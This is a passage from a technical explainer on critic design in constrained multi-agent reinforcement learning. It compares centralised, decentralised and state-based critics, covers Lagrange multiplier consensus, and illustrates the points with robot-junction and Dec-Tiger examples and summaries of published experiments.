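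|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: first** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: second** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: third** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents get the highest reward, 11, only if both choose the first action. If both begin by choosing at random, agent 1's first action is worth $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 \approx -6.3$ on average, and its third is worth about 3.7. Agent 2 also does best with its third action, so both drift towards the third action and a reward of 5. A centralised critic quickly learns that the joint first action is worth 11, but each actor's update still averages that value with the −30 and the 0. In 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that agents with either kind of critic settled on 5, while a single controller that chose both actions found the 11.

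### More noise in each update

The averages are equal, but individual updates differ. With a local critic, the value of an action depends only on the agent's own history and action. With a joint critic, it also varies with what the others happened to observe and do. Lyu and colleagues proved that this can only add variance. Apart from a constant factor, the difference in total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{centralised}] - \mathrm{Var}[\text{decentralised}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\,\|\nabla \log \pi_i\|^2\Big] \ge 0.$$

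At the junction, the joint critic's predictions of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.25, while the local critic always predicts 0.5 and so has zero variance. Getting an estimate with a standard error of 0.05 for the cost of going requires averaging the joint critic's predictions over 100 crossings. If the other robot goes with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the extra noise is largest at $p = 0.5$ and disappears when that robot always goes or always waits.

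The noise can come from the other agents' actions or from their observations. In the Guess Game, two agents each receive a random binary observation and must guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both are right, loses 10 if both are wrong, and gets 0 if only one is right. The local value of every guess is 0. The joint value is 10 in a quarter of cases, −10 in a quarter and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 50.

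In another version, the agents can also choose a safe option that gives a reward of 5 if both take it. Agents with decentralised critics learned to take it reliably, while those with a centralised critic did so less consistently. Raising the stakes from 10 to 100 increased this inconsistency, and larger batches of data reduced it.

A centralised critic also does not solve the noise problem in Lowe and colleagues' coin-toss example. The game lasts one step, so the exact joint value is the reward, and the actors receive the same noisy estimate as without a critic. With exact local critics, the first action has value $0.5^{N-1}$ and the second has value 0, so the estimate points the right way unless every agent chooses the second action. For ten agents, exact local critics raise the chance of a correct direction from 0.1% to 99.9%. However, each step is tiny, and a local critic would have to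 learn the value 0.002 from the same rare successes.

### Noise against outdated values

In practice, critics are never exact, and policies change while the critics learn. Suppose the hidden robot starts to go 90% of the time instead of 50%. The true expected cost of going is now 0.9, but the local critic still predicts 0.5, so training underestimates the danger. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first robot must go 22 more times before the average error falls from 0.4 to below 0.04.

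The joint critic needs no correction, because going still costs 1 if the other robot goes and 0 if it waits. The first case now comes up more often in the data. The choice is therefore between the joint critic's noisy estimate, which adapts immediately, and the decentralised critic's steady one, which may be out of date.

The joint critic's advantage is less clear in longer tasks. If the robots have three more junctions ahead, the joint value of the current action depends on how both will behave there, so it also becomes outdated when either robot changes its policy. Lyu and colleagues (2021) still expect centralised critics to learn more stably in teams of moderate size, because their training targets do not vary with unknown actions. They describe the result as a trade-off between bias and variance, in which decentralised critics tend to have more error in their values and centralised critics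 add more noise to the actors' updates.

### What changes under a cost budget

Lyu and colleagues studied only reward, but their result extends to a constrained team as long as the Lagrange multiplier stays fixed, because the combined signal $r - \lambda c$ is then itself a reward. With exact values, centralised and decentralised critics therefore give each actor the same average update on that signal.

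A joint cost critic alone therefore doesn't solve the coordination problem at the junction. Suppose $\lambda = 3$ and both robots go half the time. For each robot, going adds 1 to the reward and 0.5 to the expected cost, so it is worth $1 - 3 \times 0.5 = -0.5$ compared with waiting. Both robots go less often until each goes a third of the time, when going and waiting are worth the same. The combined value is then $2/3 - 3 \times 1/9 = 1/3$, whereas it would be 1 if one robot always went and the other always waited.

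The joint critics contain the information that this arrangement is better, but at one third the average update is zero with either kind of critic. This balance is unstable. If one robot starts to go slightly more often, the other gains by waiting, and the difference grows. The joint critic's extra noise can start this divergence, so it may help here.

The multiplier also affects how noisy a centralised critic's updates are. When the first robot goes, the combined value is $2 - \lambda$ if the other goes and 1 if it waits. The variance is $(1-\lambda)^2/4$, which is 0 at $\lambda = 1$, 1 at $\lambda = 3$ and 4 at $\lambda = 5$. A large multiplier can therefore make the updates much noisier when the team most needs to reduce its violations.

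When the multiplier $\lambda$ changes, the averages remain equal at each new value if the reward and cost critics are exact for the current policies. But the agents then change their behaviour, and local critics have to relearn its effects. A centralised cost critic should therefore have its largest advantage while $\lambda$ is changing quickly.

The equality holds for the plain policy gradient, but MAPPO-Lagrangian clips its updates. Once an action's probability has moved outside the clipping range, the update depends on the sign of each sampled advantage. Noise can change that sign, so two critics that agree on average can still produce different average updates. MACPO's limits on each step cause a similar problem.

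### Critics that do not take actions as input

The variance result applies directly to action-value critics, such as $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian use state-value critics, which take no actions as input.

If both robots at the junction go half the time, a centralised and a decentralised critic of this kind both predict a cost of 0.25. If the first robot goes, the actual cost is 1 or 0, so the estimated cost advantage is 0.75 or −0.25 with either critic. The other robot's action adds the same noise with both critics because the estimate uses the actual cost.

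A centralised critic can even reduce the noise in the gradient. Suppose the second robot goes whenever its own camera shows a clear road, which happens half the time, and the first robot has no access to that image. The centralised critic, which has both robots' histories, predicts a cost of 0.5 when the road is clear and 0 otherwise, while a local critic always predicts 0.25. If a single parameter, the log-odds of going, controls the first robot's policy, both critics give an average gradient of 0.125, but the gradient's variance is about 0.016 with the centralised critic and 0.031 with the local one.

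The effect can reverse at earlier steps, where training relies on the critic's prediction for the next moment instead of a cost that has already occurred. A joint prediction, unlike a local one, varies with the other agents' histories. The theorem therefore does not establish which critic gives MAPPO-Lagrangian less noisy updates. MAPPO-Lagrangian's critics also take the global state without the agents' histories, which can bias the updates of actors with memory.

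Lyu and colleagues' pseudocode also uses critics that do not take actions as input, so their experiments are better evidence about common practice than about the variance theorem.

### What the experiments found

The 2021 experiments compared critics that received one agent's history with critics that received all agents' histories. Neither type received the true state, so access to it could not explain the results. Most comparisons used 20 runs per method.

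| Task and team | What the agents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, two agents | Listen for a tiger, then open the same safe door | Decentralised better |
| Cleaner, two agents | Split up to cover a maze | Decentralised better |
| Find Treasure, two agents | Hold a door open for a teammate | Decentralised more reliable |
| Cross and Antipodal | Reach targets without colliding | Decentralised more reliable |
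| Capture Target, two agents | Reach a moving target together | Centralised fell behind as the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12 |
| Move Box, two agents | Carry a box to a far goal worth 100 or a near one worth 10 | Both chose the near goal |
| Go Together, two agents | Reach a goal while keeping a suitable distance | Similar |
| Small Box Pushing, two or three agents | Push boxes to a goal | Similar |
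| Predator and Prey, three agents | Catch a faster opponent | Similar |
| StarCraft, two to five agents | Win easy battles | Similar |

The centralised critic was not clearly better on any of these tasks. Lyu and colleagues concluded that stable updates to the actors seemed to matter more than stable learning of the critic. But the teams were small, and the StarCraft tests used only easy maps because basic versions of both methods struggled on harder ones.

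In Dec-Tiger, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening gives the team a reward of −2 and correctly indicates the tiger's location 85% of the time. The team receives 20 if the agents open the safe door together, −50 if they open the tiger's door together, and −100 if they open different doors. Agents with the centralised critic stopped listening and always opened the same agreed door immediately, for an average reward of −15.

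That choice makes sense when teammates are unpredictable. If each agent listens twice and then follows its own evidence, they open different doors about a quarter of the time, and the team averages −16.175. Listening is worthwhile only if the agents learn to coordinate their later actions. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to noisy updates, which kept changing the policies and made that coordination harder to learn.

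Lowe and colleagues, by contrast, found better coordination with critics that see every agent. In one task, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. The listener reached the right one 84.0% of the time with MADDPG and 32.0% with DDPG, the corresponding method with independent critics. In a navigation task with two agents, those trained by MADDPG had almost half as many collisions per episode as those trained by DDPG and ended slightly closer to their targets. Foerster and colleagues also reported that COMA significantly outperformed other multi-agent actor-critic methods on average in StarCraft battles, but its counterfactual baseline also contributed to that result.

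The difference may arise because MADDPG reuses up to a million stored experiences, including ones from when the other agents behaved differently. An independent critic has no input that explains why the same action once led to a different result, whereas a centralised critic receives the other agents' actions. Outdated data therefore cause more trouble for independent critics in MADDPG's setting than in Lyu and colleagues', where training uses experience from the current policies. The equal-gradient theorem does not cover MADDPG, which also uses deterministic actors. Lowe and colleagues did not test a centralised critic with fresh data only, so their results do not show how much of the benefit of joint information depends on reusing old experience.

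Of these tasks, the navigation ones are closest to a safety problem. Both groups penalised collisions within the reward, which amounts to fixing the Lagrange multiplier in advance, and neither set a limit on collisions. MADDPG's centralised critics, trained on reused data, reduced collisions, while in Cross and Antipodal a centralised critic trained on fresh data made learning less reliable.

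## What happens when the critic sees the true state and the agents do not?

Many critics take only the true state as input, which a simulator can supply during training. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* calls this "typically a bad idea" when agents see only part of the world. The agents act on what they have observed, and the state does not include those observations. MADDPG and COMA popularised state-only critics, on the reasoning that exact information must help more than the agents' partial records. The equal-gradient result for centralised and decentralised critics does not apply to state-only critics, because it covers only critics that take histories.

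### Why looking earns no credit

Suppose a fallen box blocks the junction on 20% of trips. As a robot approaches, it can choose whether to look ahead. If it looks and finds the box, it waits, and its future cost is 0. If it doesn't look, it always crosses, and hitting the box incurs a cost of 1. Early in training, the robot looks half the time.

Looking changes what the robot knows but not the state of the world. When the box is there, the robot reaches the junction in the same state whether or not it looked, so a state-based cost critic must make the same prediction in both cases. That prediction is 0.5 because half of these visits end in a collision.

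| Situation at the junction | Actual future cost | State critic | Own-history critic | History-plus-state critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box present, robot looked | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Box present, robot did not look | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Road clear, robot looked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road clear, robot did not look | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When the box is present, the state critic predicts a cost of 0.5 both before and after the robot decides whether to look, so looking and skipping both have an estimated cost advantage of zero. A critic that also receives the robot's history predicts 0 after a look and 1 after a skip, which gives advantages of −0.5 and 0.5.

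The state critic can still train the robot to wait once it has found the box, because crossing then incurs a cost of 1, compared with a predicted cost of 0.5. But the robot does not learn to look for the box.

Raising the Lagrange multiplier does not help, because the multiplier is applied to an advantage of zero. If looking takes time and lowers the reward by 0.1, the robot learns to stop looking, whatever the value of the multiplier. It can then reduce collisions only by crossing less often. Suppose each crossing earns 1 and the budget is 0.05. A robot that never looks can cross on at most a quarter of trips, for an average reward of 0.25. A robot that always looks crosses on the 80% of trips when the road is clear and never hits the box. Its average reward is 0.7 after subtracting 0.1 for looking. A biased cost critic can therefore leave a team within its budget but with much less reward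 than it could have earned.

The credit disappears completely only if the advantage estimate covers a single step. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian use generalised advantage estimation, which adds the errors from later steps, with weights typically multiplied by about 0.95 per step. If the robot looks and then waits at the next step, the later error is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, and looking receives $0.95 \times (-0.5) = -0.475$, which is nearly right. If the junction is 20 steps away, looking receives only about −0.18, and at 50 steps about −0.04 (ignoring discounting). The bias is therefore most harmful when information becomes useful long after the agent gathers it.

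### When state values are biased

Lyu and colleagues proved the general result in 2022 and later extended it. To train actors that act on histories, the correct value is $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$. A state value gives the same result on average if

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, \mathbf{a}) \mid \mathbf{h}\big].$$

To show that this can fail, they take two joint histories that imply the same distribution over states but lead the agents to behave differently later. The right-hand side is the same for both histories, but the left-hand side differs. They also prove that the error can carry over to the policy gradient, but do not bound its size. An actor trained this way loses the usual guarantee of converging to a local optimum. Baisero and Amato had already found the problem for single agents in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021).

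Defining a state value takes some care because the probability of an action in a given state can change as agents gather observations during an episode. Lyu and colleagues therefore use the frequency of each action over all visits to the state, with less weight on later visits.

Their Dec-Tiger example shows the effect of this averaging. Two agents that listen twice and then follow their own evidence receive an average reward of −16.175, made up of −4 for listening and −12.175 for opening a door. The state includes the tiger's position but not how many times the agents have listened. Because the agents listen on two of their three visits to the state, the state value is calculated as if each later step had a two-thirds chance of being another listen. The first listen is then followed by two more on average, for a total of three instead of two, and the value becomes $-6 - 12.175 = -18.175$.

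The gap can be much larger. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are about to open the right-hand door together, which is worth 19.93 on average. Listening once more before opening it would lower that to 17.93. The state value of listening is still −18.175, whichever door hides the tiger.

The bias vanishes when the state contains everything in the history that affects future reward or cost. This holds if the agents have no memory and the state fully determines their observations. The bias can remain for memoryless agents if their observations are partly random. For example, a robot whose camera fails at random may act differently in the same state depending on whether the last image arrived, and the state value averages over both cases. Baisero and Amato find that state values for memoryless agents are unbiased only under stronger assumptions.

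The bias also vanishes if what the agents remember makes no difference to what follows. Lyu and colleagues give the example of two agents that must meet in a grid without seeing each other. Both can learn during training to go to the centre and wait there, so neither needs to remember where it has been.

Lyu and colleagues also prove that updates from an unbiased state critic are at least as noisy as those from a joint-history critic, because the true state can vary even when the agents' histories are the same. A biased state critic may be less noisy, but that does not always help. In Dec-Tiger, for example, the state value of listening does not vary, so it cannot help the agents learn when to stop listening.

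### Adding the history back

The repair is to give the critic both the history and the state. Averaged over the states that are possible given a history, its values equal the history values:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) \mid \mathbf{h}\big].$$

The actors therefore receive the correct update on average. The proof uses only the definition of a value as an expected total, so it applies to a cost critic as well as a reward critic. In the hazard example, the critic can now distinguish a robot that looked from one that did not, so looking receives full credit.

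The price is noisier updates. Apart from a constant factor, the extra variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{history-state}] - \mathrm{Var}[\text{history}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) \mid \mathbf{h}\big)\,\|\nabla \log \pi_i\|^2\Big] \ge 0.$$

For a robot that has not looked, the cost of crossing is 1 if the box is there and 0 if it is not. A history critic always predicts 0.2, while a history-state critic predicts 1 on a fifth of trips and 0 on the rest, with a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Once the robot has looked, its history reveals the state and this variance disappears. Lyu and colleagues rank the three unbiased critics by the noise in their updates, which is lowest for a critic on one agent's history, higher for a joint-history critic, and highest for a history-state critic.

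The same variance of 0.16 makes the history critic harder to train. Its target for crossing without looking is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, so the critic needs many trips to settle on 0.2. The history-state critic has a fixed target in each case and can learn it from a few examples. Adding the state moves the noise from the critic's training targets to the actor's updates. Which critic works better depends on whether it is harder to learn the values or to update the actor with them.

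As with joint critics, this ranking applies only to critics that take actions as input. The critics in MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian do not, so giving them the agents' histories would remove the bias without necessarily making the updates noisier.

### Recent theory on privileged information

Researchers call information that only the critic receives privileged. Two recent papers examine its value for single agents, without a cost limit.

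In practice, an agent keeps only a summary of its history, such as its last few observations or the internal state of a recurrent network. Different histories can then produce the same summary, which is known as aliasing. Suppose each robot remembers only its last three images. Among robots with the same three images, half looked at the junction five images ago and found the road clear, and half never looked. The chance of a box given the full history is 0 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, but given only the three images it is the average, 0.1.

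*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) compares bounds on the error of two critics, one that receives only the agent's summary and one that also receives the state. Both bounds include a term for limited training, which halves with 16 times as many updates. They also include terms for the critic's limited flexibility and for a mismatch in how the algorithm samples states. The bound for the critic without the state has an additional term for aliasing, which more training does not reduce. This term depends on how far the state probabilities implied by the summary are from those implied by the full history.

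The aliasing term is zero when the critic receives both the state and the summary. This repair is also more practical, because the critic needs the actor's memory rather than its full observation history. However, another term in the bound on the final policy may grow, because the actor's update has to fit advantages that vary with the hidden state, even though the actor cannot respond to that variation. Lambrechts and colleagues assume linear critics and a fixed rule for updating the agent's memory, and a smaller error bound does not guarantee a smaller error in every task.

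The critic does not need the whole state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proved that the critic can combine the history with any signal that depends on the state, and the average update remains correct. For the hazard, one bit recording whether the box is there would be enough.

Every such signal is allowed, so one still has to choose among them. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests. Before training, one can check whether the signal helps explain variation in future reward that the history and action do not. After training critics with and without the signal, one can check which predicts better on new episodes. A safety version would use future cost in place of reward, and might select different signals.

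In a synthetic task, the agent observed two of five features, while the reward depended almost entirely on two others. Over ten runs, learning was best when the critic received the two observed features and the two that mattered, with a score of 123,000. The score was 119,000 when the critic received the full state and 106,000 when it received only the history. The spread between runs was about 16,000 to 18,000, so the small lead over the full state could be due to chance. On twelve standard tasks, giving the critic partial signals often worked as well as or better than giving it the full state. In one memory game, training with the full state had trouble converging, which Ebi and colleagues attribute to the state's many irrelevant features. In another, a critic with no privileged information did best.

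### Where the bias shows in experiments

The clearest multi-agent evidence comes from Predator and Prey, where Lyu and colleagues found that a history-state critic outperformed critics given only the state or only the histories, especially late in training. This fits the theory, since a state critic stays biased after the early difficulties of learning values have passed. The critics performed similarly in most of the other tasks, but the history-state critic usually led in those that were more complicated or less observable. They recommend trying it first on an unfamiliar task.

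Ebi and colleagues tested a state-only critic on six single-agent navigation tasks. A critic that used their partial signal together with the history did better than the state-only critic on Car-Flag and on two versions of Memory-Four-Rooms, a task that requires memory.

Other results favour the state-only critic. COMA performed best with this critic in most of Lyu and colleagues' StarCraft scenarios. An agent there sees all units within a certain range, and units further away rarely affect what it should do. The state is also more compact than a history, which contains much that the critic has to learn to ignore. In Move Box, agents with a state-based critic learned to carry the box to the more valuable far goal, while agents with history-based critics did not. The bias happened to move the agents out of a poor solution, but the theory does not guarantee that it will help.

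Many popular benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the bias because they hide little information that the agents need. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios, with ten runs per method. They counted memory as useful if the agents' actions depended on it and it reliably raised the reward. Only 16 scenarios met both conditions.

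| Benchmark | Task | Scenarios in which memory helped |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | Move and communicate among landmarks | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | StarCraft-style battles | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX, newer maps | Battles with random starting positions | 3 of 3 |
| MaBrax | Control the joints of one robot | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi | Cooperative card game | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, first version | Prepare meals together | 0 of 5 |
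| Overcooked, second version | The same, with hidden information | 0 of 11 |

Memory can be useful even where a state critic causes little bias, so the SMAX results need not conflict with the success of state-based critics in StarCraft. For example, an agent may benefit from remembering an enemy that has moved out of range, even if it never has to give up reward to find out where enemies are. A state critic does the most harm when agents must give up reward to get information, as in Dec-Tiger or the hazard example. Memory also helps only if the algorithm can learn to use it, so the zero for Hanabi may be due to the training methods as much as the game.

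The MaBrax result matters most for safe reinforcement learning, because MaBrax is a faster version of the multi-agent robot tasks to which Gu and colleagues added costs. An earlier paper, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025), found that agents without memory outperformed those with it on these robots. In some versions, even agents that received no observations at all earned a fair amount of reward. A joint's current angle and speed largely determine how to move it, so agents have little to remember. The success of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on such robots is therefore weak evidence that their state-based critics would work where agents must search for hazards. Neither paper tested the added costs, which depend on walls and obstacles and could make memory more useful.

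### When observations fail after training

A team that learns well from partial observations may still exceed its constraint budget if its sensors behave differently in deployment than in training. The critic cannot prevent this, because only the actors run after training.

Suppose the robot has learned to look every time and to cross only if the road seems clear. After training, dirt on the camera makes the robot miss the box 10% of the time. The expected cost is $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ per trip, within the budget of 0.05. At a miss rate of 30%, the cost is 0.06, which is over budget. If the camera had been this unreliable during training, the multiplier would have risen and the robot might have learned to look twice. With independent misses, that would cut the cost to 0.018. But the multiplier and the critic are used only during training, so they can't correct the policy afterwards, however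 accurate the critic was.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, altered some agents' observations by limited amounts chosen to raise the team's safety cost. Across several benchmarks and safe learning methods, the cost rose substantially while the reward stayed close to normal, so an operator who monitored only the reward could miss the problem. The study assumes an adversary with detailed knowledge of the system, which means the results describe a bad case rather than the effect of ordinary sensor noise.

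Zhu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the increase in cost, which is proportional to the size of the disturbance and can grow with the square of the number of agents affected. The actual increase may be much smaller.

Shared costs make faster-than-proportional growth plausible. At the junction, if two robots both start to go more often, they add more collisions than the sum of what each change would add alone. The number of pairs that can interact grows roughly with the square of the number of affected agents.

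When a disturbance affects some agents, the others can sometimes compensate. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for small disturbances at the edge of the safety limit, some response by the other agents would cancel the increase in cost, provided their actions still influence that cost. But the result does not guarantee that trained actors will choose that response, and they may not know that one is needed. For example, a robot behind a wall cannot tell that another robot's camera has failed.

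There is less evidence on random noise. Tessera and colleagues added noise of up to half the normal variation of each input to the observations of trained agents in two MPE tasks. The reward fell more in the task where the agents' actions depended more on their current observations. They did not measure a safety cost.

Agents that ignore their observations can cope better with faulty sensors, but they depend on their teammates behaving as expected. In a game where four agents had to predict each other's actions, Tessera and colleagues found that agents with no observations scored about 9, close to the 10 of agents with observations and memory. They had all learned fixed patterns. When agents with different fixed behaviour replaced two of the four, every version scored between 4 and 5. The two robots at the junction face the same risk if they rely on a rule that one always goes and the other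 waits, because that rule works without cameras only until a robot that follows a different rule arrives.

A cost critic could keep running after training as a warning system, but only if its inputs are available during deployment, which rules out a critic that requires the true state. A critic based on one agent's history could run on the robot, although a faulty camera would cause errors in both the critic and the actor.

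## Can agents with their own critics keep a limit they share?

Whether a team stays within a shared budget depends on what all its agents do, but an agent that trains alone sees only its own part. It has to find out whether the team is over the limit and how much to reduce its own costs. Where the agents' costs add up, neighbours can do this by agreeing on a common Lagrange multiplier, and no agent needs the global state. Where rewards or costs depend on combinations of actions, the multiplier method can fail to find a good policy within the budget, however accurate the critics are.

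### An early comparison

*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways to train a constrained team. A joint learner has centralised critics and a single actor that chooses every agent's action. It becomes impractical as teams grow, because the actor has to choose among all combinations of the agents' actions. Independent learners each have their own actor, critics and multiplier. The third design combines centralised critics with a separate actor for each agent.

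All three designs use two kinds of critic. One learns the penalised total, which is the task cost plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, and trains the actor. The other, $V_P$, predicts the penalty alone and serves only to adjust the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + b\,(V_P(s_t) - d)\big),$$

where $b$ is a step size and $d$ is the limit. The independent learners still receive the whole team's penalty, so they have a record of the team's violations. Each must predict those violations from its own inputs, though.

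The experiments used two agents and three small tasks. In a 4×4 grid, the agents walk to the same target and incur a penalty of 1 whenever they enter the same cell. In a coin game on a 3×3 grid, they incur a penalty when one collects a coin of the other's colour. In a navigation task with continuous positions, they move towards landmarks and incur a penalty for colliding. The table shows the average penalty per episode after training.

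| Task | Limit | Joint learner | Independent learners | Centralised critics, separate actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (median of 10 runs) | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.127 | 0.064 |
| Grid (median of 10 runs) | 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.221 | 0.217 |
| Grid (median of 10 runs) | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.346 | 0.405 |
| Coin game (median of 10 runs) | 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.211 | 0.208 |
| Navigation (one run) | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.132 |

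The task costs in navigation were 18.6 for the joint learner, 22.9 for the independent learners and 17.9 for the centralised critics with separate actors. The last design exceeded the limit by 32%, so its task cost is not directly comparable with the other two.

A single run is weak evidence here because training depends on random starting weights and random exploration, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much the results would vary. A multiplier also tends to make the penalty oscillate around the limit, so the final figure depends partly on when training stops. The order can easily change too. In the grid results, at a limit of 0.1, the independent learners exceeded the limit and the learners with centralised critics stayed under it, which is the reverse of the navigation result.

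The multiplier's update may also have contributed to the excess. The limit applies to the expected penalty over a whole episode, but the update uses the predicted penalty from the current state, even when little of the episode remains. The average prediction can then be lower than the full episode's penalty, which lets the multiplier settle too low. All three designs share this weakness, so the critics' inputs may not be the cause of a violation.

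### When every agent complies and the team does not

Diddigi and colleagues gave every agent the team's penalty. If agents count only the violations they are involved in, each can appear to comply while the team exceeds its limit.

Suppose three robots share an aisle, and the team may average at most 0.1 collisions per shift. Each pair collides with probability 0.04 per shift. A robot belongs to two pairs, so it records 0.08 collisions on average, which is under the limit, but the team has three pairs and averages 0.12, which is over. In a team of $n$ robots like these, the team's total is $n/2$ times what each robot records, or ten times with 20 robots.

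Dividing the budget in advance prevents the excess but can leave much of it unused. Suppose two buildings may draw a combined average of 6 kW from the grid, and one needs 5 kW and the other 1 kW. If each is limited to 3 kW, the first falls 2 kW short and the second leaves 2 kW unused.

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson found this failure in a simulated district of buildings with batteries and solar panels (*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, 2026). Two of the buildings had twice the demand of the others. When each building adjusted its own multiplier against an equal share of the limit, the multipliers of those two rose to the cap of 15. The district stayed within its grid limit, but only by postponing more and more of its demand.

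### Agreeing on a price with neighbours

Agents can avoid dividing the budget rigidly if they share the price of cost instead. Each agent $i$ keeps its own copy of the multiplier, averages it with its neighbours' copies, and then adjusts it according to its own cost:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \Big[\sum_j w_{ij}\lambda_j + \eta\Big(c_i - \frac{d}{N}\Big)\Big]_+.$$

Here $c_i$ is the agent's average cost, $d/N$ is an equal share of the budget among $N$ agents, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s copy. Suppose the weights are doubly stochastic, which means that the weights each agent gives add up to 1 and so do the weights it receives. Averaging then leaves the team's mean multiplier unchanged. As long as no copy reaches zero, the mean changes only by

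$$\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\sum_i c_i - d\Big).$$

This update has the same form as a central controller's, although no agent knows the total. In the two-building example, one building is 2 kW over its equal share and the other is 2 kW under. The two adjustments cancel, so the common price stays the same while the pair is exactly on budget.

Kahe and Kebriaei (2024) use an update of this kind in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*. Each agent receives only its own costs, but updating its actor requires an estimate of how an action affects the team's average cost. After each temporal-difference update, every agent therefore also averages its critic's weights with those of its neighbours, so the critics' weights converge without a central trainer.

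These critics are still centralised, because they take the global state and all agents' actions as input. Only the costs are private.

Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the agents' multipliers converge almost surely to the same value. The proof requires a sufficiently connected network and step sizes that shrink over time, with the critics learning fastest, the actors more slowly and the multipliers slowest. They also state that the constraints hold if this shared value settles strictly inside its permitted range, because a multiplier below its upper bound would keep rising if the team were over budget.

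The paper applies that condition to each agent's cost separately, which is too strict because a positive multiplier could then settle only if every agent's cost equalled the budget. That is impossible in the paper's experiment, where one agent's constraint cost is always zero. The argument works if the condition applies to the average cost across agents, which is what the constraint limits.

There is also a bound on how far the result can be from the best policy, but it is too loose to be very useful. One of its terms is the largest possible size of the optimal multipliers. When costs are between 0 and 1, that term is at least 1, as large as the whole range of the average task cost.

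The experiment was a market game with ten market states and five producers, each choosing from ten production levels, which gives a million combinations of state and actions. The multipliers converged and the constraint violation stayed near zero. Kahe and Kebriaei did not compare their method with a centralised one.

### Sharing policies instead of multipliers

Safe Dec-PG, which Lu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), also has no central controller, but its agents keep their multipliers private. Each agent has its own safety limit, which may depend on everyone's actions. With costs and upper limits in place of the paper's safety rewards and lower limits, the updates are

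$$\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_j w_{ij}\theta_j - \beta g_i, \qquad \lambda_i \leftarrow P\big[(1-\rho\mu)\lambda_i + \rho\,(J_C^i - d_i)\big].$$

The vector $\theta_i$ is agent $i$'s copy of the whole team's policy parameters, and $g_i$ is its estimate of the team's average gradient. The step sizes are $\beta$ and $\rho$, and $\mu$ is a small term that shrinks over time and steadies the multiplier. $P$ keeps the multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum. Neighbours exchange $\theta_i$ and $g_i$, and each agent updates $g_i$ by averaging it with its neighbours' estimates and adding the latest change in its own gradient.

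One agent's private limit can influence the others through these gradients. Suppose robot A keeps exceeding its collision limit because robot B cuts in front of it. A's copy of the policy includes B's parameters, so the penalty changes A's gradient for those parameters. This change reaches B as neighbours average their estimates, and B learns to slow down without receiving A's multiplier.

This approach requires extra memory and communication. Every agent stores a policy for every member of the team, so five agents hold 25 policies between them and 100 agents would hold 10,000. Every agent must also observe the global state and all actions. Safe Dec-PG estimates gradients and costs directly from sampled episodes, without critics.

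Lu and colleagues prove that the method approaches a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero, the multipliers have stopped changing and the copies of the policy match. Apart from logarithmic factors, reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates, and each update needs more sampled episodes as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many updates and 64 times as many episodes. The policy at a stationary point may not be the best one, and it can exceed a limit if a multiplier has reached its maximum.

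In the main experiment, five agents moved to separate landmarks while trying to keep their distance from each other. Safe Dec-PG had much better safety scores than a decentralised method without constraints, and similar task rewards. A comparison with an unconstrained baseline cannot show whether a centralised constrained method would have done better.

### Adjusting the price after training

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues keep updating the multiplier after training. Each agent's actor takes the multiplier as an extra input, $\pi_i(a_i \mid s_i, \lambda_i)$, and trains on a wide range of values. A building thus learns in advance how to behave when the multiplier puts a low or high weight on cost. During operation, the building adjusts its multiplier after each step, using the cost just observed, and then moves it towards the average of its neighbours' multipliers.

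This is the only one of the three methods in which agents need just their own state, and it makes the strongest assumptions about the problem. One agent's actions must not affect another's state, and the team's rewards and costs must be sums of the individual agents' rewards and costs. Buildings that share a power limit fit these assumptions reasonably well, but robots that can collide do not, because a collision depends on two robots.

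The theory bounds the eventual excess over the budget by

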